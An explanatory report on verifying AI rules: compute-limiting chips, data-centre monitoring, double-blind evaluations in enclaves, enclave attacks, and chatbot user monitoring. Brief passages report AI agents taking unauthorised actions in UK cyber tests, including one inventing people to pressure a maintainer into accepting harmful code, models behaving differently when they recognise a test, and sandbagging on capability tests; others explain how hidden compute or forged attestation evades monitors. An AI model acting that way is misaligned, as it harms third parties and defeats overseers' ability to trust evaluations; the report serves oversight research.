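Harack and colleagues write that the neutral centre's security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. They still expect that with about five years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, which they can't do today.

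### Chips that enforce the rules

The neutral centre finds violations after they happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that can also prevent them. It is a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip and a second, simpler "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and has access to everything that passes in or out. It can sign statements about what the chip did and stop the chip from running a forbidden job. If someone tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys. Its makers could also design it to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

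The guarantee processors in many chips could combine their detailed records into a general statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the actual number. They would encrypt other data so that only a chosen recipient, such as the chip's owner, a regulator or another flexHEG, could read it. A regulator could therefore receive only the facts a rule requires.

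The same encryption would let a developer put its model on chips owned by another country. That country could use the model without the developer reading its requests, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. If the case held, users would have more privacy than on an ordinary AI service, and the developer would have more control over misuse than if it had handed over the weights.

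Some rules would be much harder to enforce privately. A flexHEG could stop training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might deliberately train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The chips might be able to show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without exposing training details.

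The proposal leaves open who would write the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months or else block the chip. This would keep security fixes current and let the rules keep up with new dangers, but it would also give more power to whoever approves the updates, because permission to use the chip would expire without them. If every update needed the signatures of five states, any one of them could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

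Petrie and colleagues include some protections. The design would be open source, and the parts that destroy secrets after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them remotely. Another option is a class of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect users from a hostile quorum but would also keep a use permitted even if it later turned out to be dangerous.

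Harack and colleagues discuss a related arrangement in which a country's chips need licences from a system that the other side controls. If both countries accept this apparent vulnerability, each loses the use of some chips by leaving the treaty. The researchers compare this to the mutual vulnerability behind nuclear deterrence.

Time is another difficulty. Harack and colleagues expect chips with new built-in mechanisms to take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, whereas equipment placed outside the chips might take only months to design and install. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the flexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

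### A hundred chips out of 10,000

A country can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for AI. Even if a developer shows a verifier every job in its log, the verifier can't be sure that the developer didn't run other jobs and leave them out.

Attestation doesn't show everything a machine is running, because a signed report covers only one enclave. The operator can start a second enclave on the same machine and run a different model in it, and neither enclave can detect the other. The data centre could therefore break the rules even if every report the auditor receives is true.

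Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates how little hidden work would matter. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose the operator hides 1% of the capacity:

100 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

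The figure of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in MIRI's draft treaty. Gloria Z rounds the result to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. For instance, chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at half speed the run would take about 230 days.

By the same calculation, a verifier trying to keep hidden work below 10²⁴ operations over a year could overlook at most about 32 chips running at full speed. Larger sites need more precise accounting, because 32 chips are 0.3% of a data centre with 10,000 chips but only 0.03% of one with 100,000.

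A known set of chips can perform only a certain number of operations a day, so the more of that capacity the declared jobs account for, the less is left for undeclared ones. A developer hiding a job would have to invent other jobs or exaggerate real ones to account for the capacity it used. Checking that the declarations are accurate therefore also helps the verifier check that they are complete, as long as the verifier knows about all the chips.

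### What each remedy would reveal

**Network metering** reveals very little. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator might try to smuggle information past the hashes by hiding it in the exact timing of packets or in technical fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers. To prevent this, the proposed device retimes the packets and replaces those numbers with random ones that the operator and verifier generate together, so that neither can choose them. The device might also send the operator's secrets to the verifier, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then confirm that it consists only of correct hashes.

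The meter makes it hard to get a forbidden model out through the cables unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the operator from training one. It relies on guards and sensors to stop someone from carrying the model out of the building.

**Recomputing random samples** catches false entries in the log. A sealed facility runs the chosen jobs again and reports only whether the results match, but it has to handle the users' data and the model. Exact repetition is also difficult because running the same job twice produces small numerical differences, and an operator could hide information in differences that look like noise.

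In a quicker test, a chip has to do a calculation with a piece of the model it is supposed to be holding. If another model is in the chip's memory, the chip can't finish in time. The test reveals almost nothing about the users.

**Power readings** can reveal work that is missing from the log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded readings during permitted work. A program then flagged readings that didn't match. In 188 test episodes, the chip alternated between permitted work and hidden training. The program detected every episode, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

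At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A hidden job that ran for months would set off many alarms, so a verifier could look for chips that are flagged repeatedly, although an operator might move the work from chip to chip. The method can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording normal work, because the program can then learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

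Detailed power readings are useful but risky. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a chip even in confidential mode. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second. Readings averaged over time for a whole building are much safer, but 32 chips would be hard to notice in them. One compromise would be to analyse the detailed readings inside a sealed system and release only the alarms.

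The same problem is worse with performance counters, which record what a chip's components are doing. They could help an auditor compare declared jobs with actual activity, but Gloria Z notes that an attack called CounterSEVeillance used them to extract secrets from enclaves.

**Chip registers** list each AI chip from the factory onwards, with its owner and perhaps its location. They address a gap in the other methods, since a sensor can't measure a chip in a building nobody knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared chips out of their design. A register doesn't record what the chips compute, but if it showed where an army keeps its chips, an enemy could use it to choose targets.

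A register won't include chips from a secret factory or the black market. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes interviewing people involved in building data centres, such as hardware vendors and cooling technicians, which could uncover a hidden site. It also proposes whistleblower programmes and sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips. These methods protect a company's data better than reading its logs would, but they intrude more on the people who work there.

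| Remedy | What it can catch | What the verifier learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network metering | Forbidden results leaving by cable | Hashes, and roughly how much traffic there was | Work whose results stay inside |
| Recomputing samples | False or exaggerated log entries | Whether each sample matches | Jobs that are not in the log |
| Averaged power readings | Large amounts of undeclared work | How busy the building is | A few dozen hidden chips |
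| Detailed power readings and counters | Small amounts of undeclared work | Possibly private data, unless a sealed system does the analysis | Work the operator has disguised as normal |
| Chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | Who has chips, and perhaps where | Chips made or traded in secret |

Hashes and registers reveal the least about the computing itself, but they can't find a hidden job that stays inside a declared building. Finding a small one requires detailed measurements. Privacy and safety are therefore hardest to combine when checking completeness, which Gloria Z lists among the problems with no settled design. The best hope is probably to use several remedies together, because an operator would then have to make a false account match the evidence from the network, the power supply and the recomputed samples.

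### A dishonest company and a hostile state

How strong the checks must be depends on who might cheat. Suppose a national law requires AI companies to run a safety filter on every request. A company might switch the filter off to save money, or a rogue employee might tamper with a server. But the company buys its chips from a manufacturer that has little reason to help it cheat. The government can also send inspectors, demand records, and fine the company if it refuses.

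Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models of this kind. Their security has failed before, but a company that exploited a flaw would risk its business to avoid a fairly small cost. A domestic regulator could also build its own "neutral" centre and let industry and civil liberties groups inspect it, which would show the public that officials can't read personal data.

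In a treaty between hostile states, the prover is a government that may want to train a forbidden model in secret, and several of the assumptions behind commercial security then fail:

- **The operator can't easily attack the hardware.** Cloud companies use locked cages and cameras to keep employees away from the chips. A state that owns the building can take a chip to a laboratory and spend years trying to extract its keys.
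- **The chipmaker is honest.** Anyone who holds a manufacturer's signing keys can forge a report for a chip that doesn't exist. A government could order a manufacturer in its own country to do this, so Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably can't rely only on manufacturers from one country.
- **Somebody can compel cooperation.** If a powerful state refuses an inspection, the other side can only treat the refusal as evidence and decide how to respond.
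- **The verifier only wants to check the rule.** A rival government has its own spies, and would like to use the inspections to find military secrets.

Commercial products may also have weaknesses that no business has a reason to fix. Gloria Z expects a hostile state to look first for steps that people have stopped taking seriously, such as overdue software updates or signature checks that no longer verify anything.

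Harack and colleagues respond by not relying on any single device. The chips and the network equipment can produce separate commitments to the same work, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat both. The commitments could even come from three devices, one each built by the prover, the verifier and a third country. A mismatch would trigger an alarm, so nobody would have to trust a device made by a rival.

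Harack and colleagues also propose a way to check military chips without revealing where they are. Both sides would inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, then seal the container. The owner could move it anywhere while equipment inside kept sending evidence that nobody had opened it. If contact stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection. But a rival could set off a large electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from the time at which its sensors registered the event. The owner could shield the container and let only a sealed system process the sensor data, though they describe such countermeasures as speculative.

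### Where the United States and China stood in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to need such a treaty, had just held their first AI dialogue when President Xi visited Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 24 September 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did announce a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of these plans. The descriptions match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", and neither mentions verification.

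President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

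That promise would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of detailed rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work, because the devices move around and armies guard their secrets. The available designs are much better suited to checking a limit on training in large data centres, but such a limit is also closer to the kind of global rule that Trump rejected. Preparing the equipment for it would take at least a year, and perhaps several. If the two governments don't start until they want a treaty, the treaty will have to begin without a reliable way for them to check each other.

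## Experiments: what private evaluations and secure hardware have shown

Nobody has run the treaty schemes in a working data centre, but researchers have tried a smaller piece of the same idea, the double-blind evaluation, in which the developer can't see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Two pilots, in 2024 and 2026, ran these evaluations inside enclaves.

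Evaluators normally send their questions through the developer's service, so the developer receives them. If some of the questions end up in training data, even by accident, the model's score rises though the model is no safer. For example, a model that refuses 80% of dangerous requests will score 85% if it has learned the right responses to a quarter of the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

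Evaluators could keep their questions secret by running the model on their own computers, but they would need its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

The first pilot brought together Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. Neither Anthropic nor the institute therefore risked exposing real secrets.

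Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and published a mock version, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks, and both organisations read and approved it. An enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud then received the real model and questions through encrypted channels, ran the test, sent the researcher the result and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

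Five questions can't show how a large evaluation would perform. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

### Gemini and the unseen prompts

The second pilot used real secrets and evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), compares a leaked benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance.

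Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used a reserve of prompts that no model had processed, covering dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

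The procedure goes like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them launches the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the questions.
4. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, blacking out any code that contains trade secrets.
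5. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

The blacked-out code might contain an instruction to copy the evaluator's questions and send them to the developer. Trask and colleagues address this risk by checking the program's elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which are not secret even when the program is. The enclave checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the developer has combined them.

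The test of Gemini ran on one virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's answers, which Google didn't see.

Trask and colleagues don't report the number of prompts, the running time or a safety score. Their paper is therefore evidence that two organisations can complete such a test with assets they care about, but not that Gemini is safe. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the 2024 pilot, by contrast, didn't protect anyone's actual confidential assets. The published descriptions of the 2026 pilot come from organisations that took part in it.

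The pilot also provides little evidence about the largest models. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The pilot's GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next goal, but the 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

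As in 2024, the human work took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A regulator that wanted to test every new model would have to make both much more routine.

### Google on every side of the test

The users of an enclave don't have to trust the cloud company completely, as long as it doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. In the 2026 pilot, however, the cloud company was also the company whose model was on trial, and AVERI depended on it in several ways:

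| Whom AVERI had to trust | For what |
|---|---|
| Intel and Nvidia | Chips that keep their keys secret and run honest firmware |
| Google, as owner of the building | Leaving the hardware alone |
| Google, as provider of attestation | Signing and verifying the report of what the enclave was running |
| Google, as maker of the operating system | Supplying a version that matched the published source code |
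| Google, as owner of the model | Proprietary code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect |

Trask and colleagues disclose the last three. The operating system's source code is open, but Google builds each version using private signing keys, so outsiders can't rebuild it and check that the hash matches. They can therefore use the hash to check that the software hasn't changed, but not to fully verify what the software is.

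The gap in the model's code matters more. Gemini relies on some proprietary operations, and replacing them all with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so the approved-list check couldn't cover everything. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

The pilot protected AVERI well against accidents, such as Google's ordinary logging saving the prompts and a later training run picking them up, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google. That may be acceptable for a voluntary test, since Google had little to gain from stealing a few prompts and would have been badly embarrassed if caught. A regulator that suspected a company of gaming its safety tests would need stronger protection.

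Google's own secrets were much safer. Its weights never left its own cloud, and it kept control of most of the surrounding system.

Running the test on another company's cloud would reduce the dependence on Google, as the 2024 pilot did by using Microsoft, which supplied neither the model nor the questions. But Google would then have to rely on an enclave to protect its weights from a competitor, and it might well refuse. The neutral data centre in the treaty designs is meant to solve the same problem between states, though nobody has built one.

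### Secret questions can still be poor questions

Even when a test is perfectly private, its usefulness depends on the questions the evaluator asks. An earlier demonstration by OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, shows how much those questions can matter. An outside evaluator searched a private set of more than 200,000 training documents for mentions of three biological agents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data, EleutherAI approved and ran it, and the evaluator received only a summary.

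The dataset contained documents that the organisers already knew to be relevant, so they could measure how well the search worked:

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| *subtilis*, a soil bacterium | 79% | 79% |
| RSV, a respiratory virus | 11% | 60% |
| Influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search for RSV missed two in five relevant documents, and about nine in ten of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. An evaluator who could read the documents would soon notice this and try better search terms, but one who sees only a summary might not. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure a method's accuracy before using it on hidden data. It left for later the problem of proving that the search had run on the promised dataset. The attestation in the double-blind pilots partly addresses that problem.

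The number of test prompts also matters. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.3% of dangerous requests has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 1,000 such requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who rephrased a request 500 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from it. A clean score on a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent attacker.

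Some safety tests also can't be run in a sealed enclave. The UK institute's cyber tests gave AI agents real access to the internet. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people who urged a maintainer to accept it. An enclave that blocks outside contact couldn't host that test. It could host a simulated internet, which would have been safer for the maintainer but might have produced different behaviour.

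Even when the questions are hidden from the developer, the model has to read them and may recognise them as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, a double-blind test will overstate their safety just as an ordinary one does.

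### The tested model and the one on sale

Developers keep changing their models, so a test result may not apply to later versions. On 9 November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a summary of its test of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its observations dated from 23 September, and METR's other work refers to the version it tested as "Model 3 Early". The released model may have behaved differently from that version, and readers can't tell from the name Mythos 5.2 whether it did.

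Without a link between the tested model and the public one, a developer could submit an unusually cautious version for testing and sell another. Cryptographic commitments could help provide that link. The enclave could publish a hash of the weights it tested, and the public service could use attestation to show that it was running weights with the same hash. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a link between their enclave and Google's public service.

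Matching weights wouldn't be enough either. Ticong notes that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive work that Fable blocks. A hash of the weights could therefore be identical for both products. The commitment would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, and the developer would need a new test, or at least a new check, whenever it changed any of them.

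Nor does testing one model give a regulator completeness, because the developer may have others that it never submitted.

### When a developer doesn't take part

All of this depends on the developer agreeing to be tested. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

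Anthropic did allow some outside testing. It chose METR to assess Mythos 5.1 before release, with ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

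It is unclear why Anthropic left out the British institute. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. But Ticong points out that Anthropic had placed similar restrictions on Mythos 5 and still let the institute test it.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico story that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but it seems inconsistent with the institute's earlier access to Mythos 5.

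The policy may not have lasted. According to a Reuters report based on the Telegraph and carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the administration had withdrawn its request by 11 October. That would allow American developers to share models with the institute again, but not require them to.

A double-blind test would have removed one possible objection, since the institute wouldn't have received the weights. The political objection would have remained, because the evaluator still learns the result, and a government may want to be the first to know that a new model is unusually good at hacking. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviews the most advanced models. Only a law, a contract or political pressure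 can make a developer accept an evaluator it doesn't want.

The institute's earlier relationship with Anthropic also gave it more access than a sealed test would. In 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, early versions of safeguards and internal security information. The researchers used these to look for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences as a result. Double-blind testing is most useful between organisations that don't trust each other enough to share this much, and those that do would lose access by switching to it.

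### What proofs and enclaves cost

The pilots used enclaves partly because they are fast. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the protected mode slows down language models on the H100. Most of the extra time goes into encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so large models, which spend longer computing on each piece of data, slow down proportionally less.

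Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing power, because they turn every step of the model's computation into mathematical statements for the verifier to check. Two systems that use them are *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) and *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024).

| Method | Size of model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkGPT) | GPT-2, roughly 0.1 billion parameters | Under 25 seconds per proof |
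| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per proof |
| GPU enclave (Zhu and colleagues) | 8 to 70 billion parameters | Usually less than 7% extra time, and almost none for the largest model |

At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 1,000 prompts would take about ten days on one machine. The proofs are small and quick to check, so the prover does almost all the work. This makes them more practical for checking a few randomly chosen answers than for a whole service. By comparison, running a ten-hour test in an enclave with a 7% overhead would add at most about 42 minutes.

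Trask and colleagues give an enclave overhead of less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the pilot. Neither enclave figure includes the time people spend reviewing code.

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves differ in what they hide as well as in speed. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer has to see the prompt to run the model and produce the proof. On its own, the proof can show that the promised model gave an answer, but it can't make a test double-blind. An enclave can do both, provided the hardware is secure.

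### Broken enclaves

In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed several times that it may not hold. Some of the attacks need physical access to the server, and others need only control of the software that runs it:

| Finding | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TEE.fail* (2025) | Secrecy of Intel and AMD enclaves, and the truth of attestation reports | Physical access to the server and control of its software | No repair for existing chips |
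| *Battering RAM* (2025) | Secrecy and integrity of memory in Intel and AMD enclaves | Brief physical access to install a device, then control of the software | No software repair |
| *RMPocalypse* (2025) | Separation between AMD enclaves and the host machine | Control of the host's software | AMD issued updates |
| *StackWarp* (2026) | Integrity of programs in AMD enclaves | Control of the host's software | AMD issued updates |

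*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, is the most worrying result for oversight. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted keys that Intel chips use to sign attestation reports, which an attacker can use to forge reports. They also showed that forged reports could undermine Nvidia's protected GPUs, because those GPUs rely on the processor beside them being genuine.

*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, describes an attack that needs a device costing about $50 but works only with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD both responded that they don't promise protection against these physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting space in a cloud company's guarded building, because the bank mainly fears hackers and other customers, who can't walk in with a device.

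An evaluator's position is different, because the people with access to the building may work for the company being tested. In the Gemini pilot, the people who could have reached the machine worked for Google, and the machine used the kind of Intel enclave that *TEE.fail* had already shown to be vulnerable. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with it, but the attestation report alone couldn't have proved that it hadn't. AVERI therefore had to rely partly on guards, cameras and Google's reputation.

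The two software attacks are less alarming in the long run because updates can fix the flaws they exploit. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde found that AMD's chips left a gap in their protection while setting it up. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found a way for the host to interfere with a program inside the enclave. Neither attack needed physical access, so a dishonest operator could have carried it out remotely. But a flaw is fixed only after someone reports it, and an attacker who found one first could keep it secret.

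### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI

An enclave can also fail while the chip works as designed. Meta built a system for WhatsApp that runs AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, inside enclaves so that Meta can't read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

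Several of the serious ones concerned attestation:

- **Unmeasured inputs.** Some settings and descriptions of the hardware reached the enclave without being covered by its hash. Someone who controlled the server could have changed how the enclave behaved while its report still looked correct.
- **Unverified updates.** The system accepted a machine's own statement about which security updates it had installed, so an outdated machine could have passed as a current one.
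- **Old reports.** The system didn't tie each report to a fresh connection. Someone who had once stolen a key from an enclave could have kept reusing its old report.

An attacker would have needed control of Meta's servers. The people with that control would mostly be Meta's own staff or someone who had broken in, whom the system was supposed to keep out. Meta patched the flaws that broke its privacy promises.

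The audit is encouraging in that outside experts found the problems before users depended on the system. But they had access to the code and were looking for mistakes. A regulator that only compared hashes would have approved the flawed version, because that version's reports were valid. The same could happen in an AI evaluation, so the evaluator needs someone to check what the hash covers as well as whether it matches.

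### Would the lattice results break encrypted computation?

Homomorphic encryption avoids these hardware problems by computing on data that stays encrypted. A developer could run its model on an evaluator's encrypted questions and return encrypted answers, without being able to read either. The method is still far too slow for large language models. It also depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve efficiently, and in November 2026 one family of those problems began to look less secure.

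The family involves lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions and extremely hard in a thousand. Cryptographers often use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster and keys smaller but might also help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found, including a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

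That conclusion doesn't automatically cover homomorphic encryption, whose main schemes also rely on structured lattices. These schemes hide data by adding small random errors, which grow with every calculation on the encrypted data. To leave room for this growth, they use much larger numbers relative to the initial errors than ML-KEM does. This makes the underlying problem easier to attack, so designers compensate by using more dimensions. An improved algorithm could therefore threaten some homomorphic systems before ML-KEM, depending on the exact problem it solves and each system's settings.

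The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, so an ordinary computer can't use it to read homomorphically encrypted data. The risk is greater for secrets that must be kept for a long time, because someone could copy an evaluator's encrypted questions about biological weapons today and wait for better machines. Designers could switch to unstructured lattices, but that would make an already slow method slower. Commitments made with hashes, and keys split among several holders using points on a line, don't depend on lattices.

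## Deployed services: what companies see and when they report users

Users of ordinary AI services have little of this protection. The company running a chatbot can usually read users' messages and the model's answers, and it uses this access to look for dangerous users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT, from the first automatic check to reporting a user to the police.

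### From an automatic flag to a police report

| Stage | What OpenAI does | Whose privacy is lost, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Software checks messages and behaviour for signs of misuse | Users in general, to the company's software |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity in context | Flagged users, to company staff |
| Ban | The company closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones | Banned users, to the company, which has to link their accounts |
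| Investigation | Staff assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts | A few users, to more staff and to experts |
| Referral | The company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others | Referred users, to the state |

The detection software includes reasoning models, blocklists and classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. It also compares hashes of files with those of known forbidden material. Most people would mind this less than a stranger reading their messages. But the company also has to be able to read the messages, so a hacker could steal them or a court could order the company to hand them over.

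Users lose more privacy when a case escalates from an automatic flag to a human reading the material or an authority learning the user's name. Reviewers read the conversation around the flagged sentence and look at patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because software can miss intent and nuance. Showing reviewers less would expose less about each flagged user, but they would probably ban more innocent users by mistake, such as novelists whose fiction was flagged.

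Some responses involve no one outside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). Other responses notify someone besides the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

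Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) also discloses that data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

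O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province's lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that a complaint describes two rejected recommendations.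 No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They are compatible with OpenAI's account, since staff might have wanted to refer a user who did not meet the written threshold.

The word "imminent" probably mattered a lot. An imminence test suits someone who plans to attack tomorrow, but the shooting came eight months after the ban. Under that test, reviewers who correctly concluded that no attack was near would not have reported the user.

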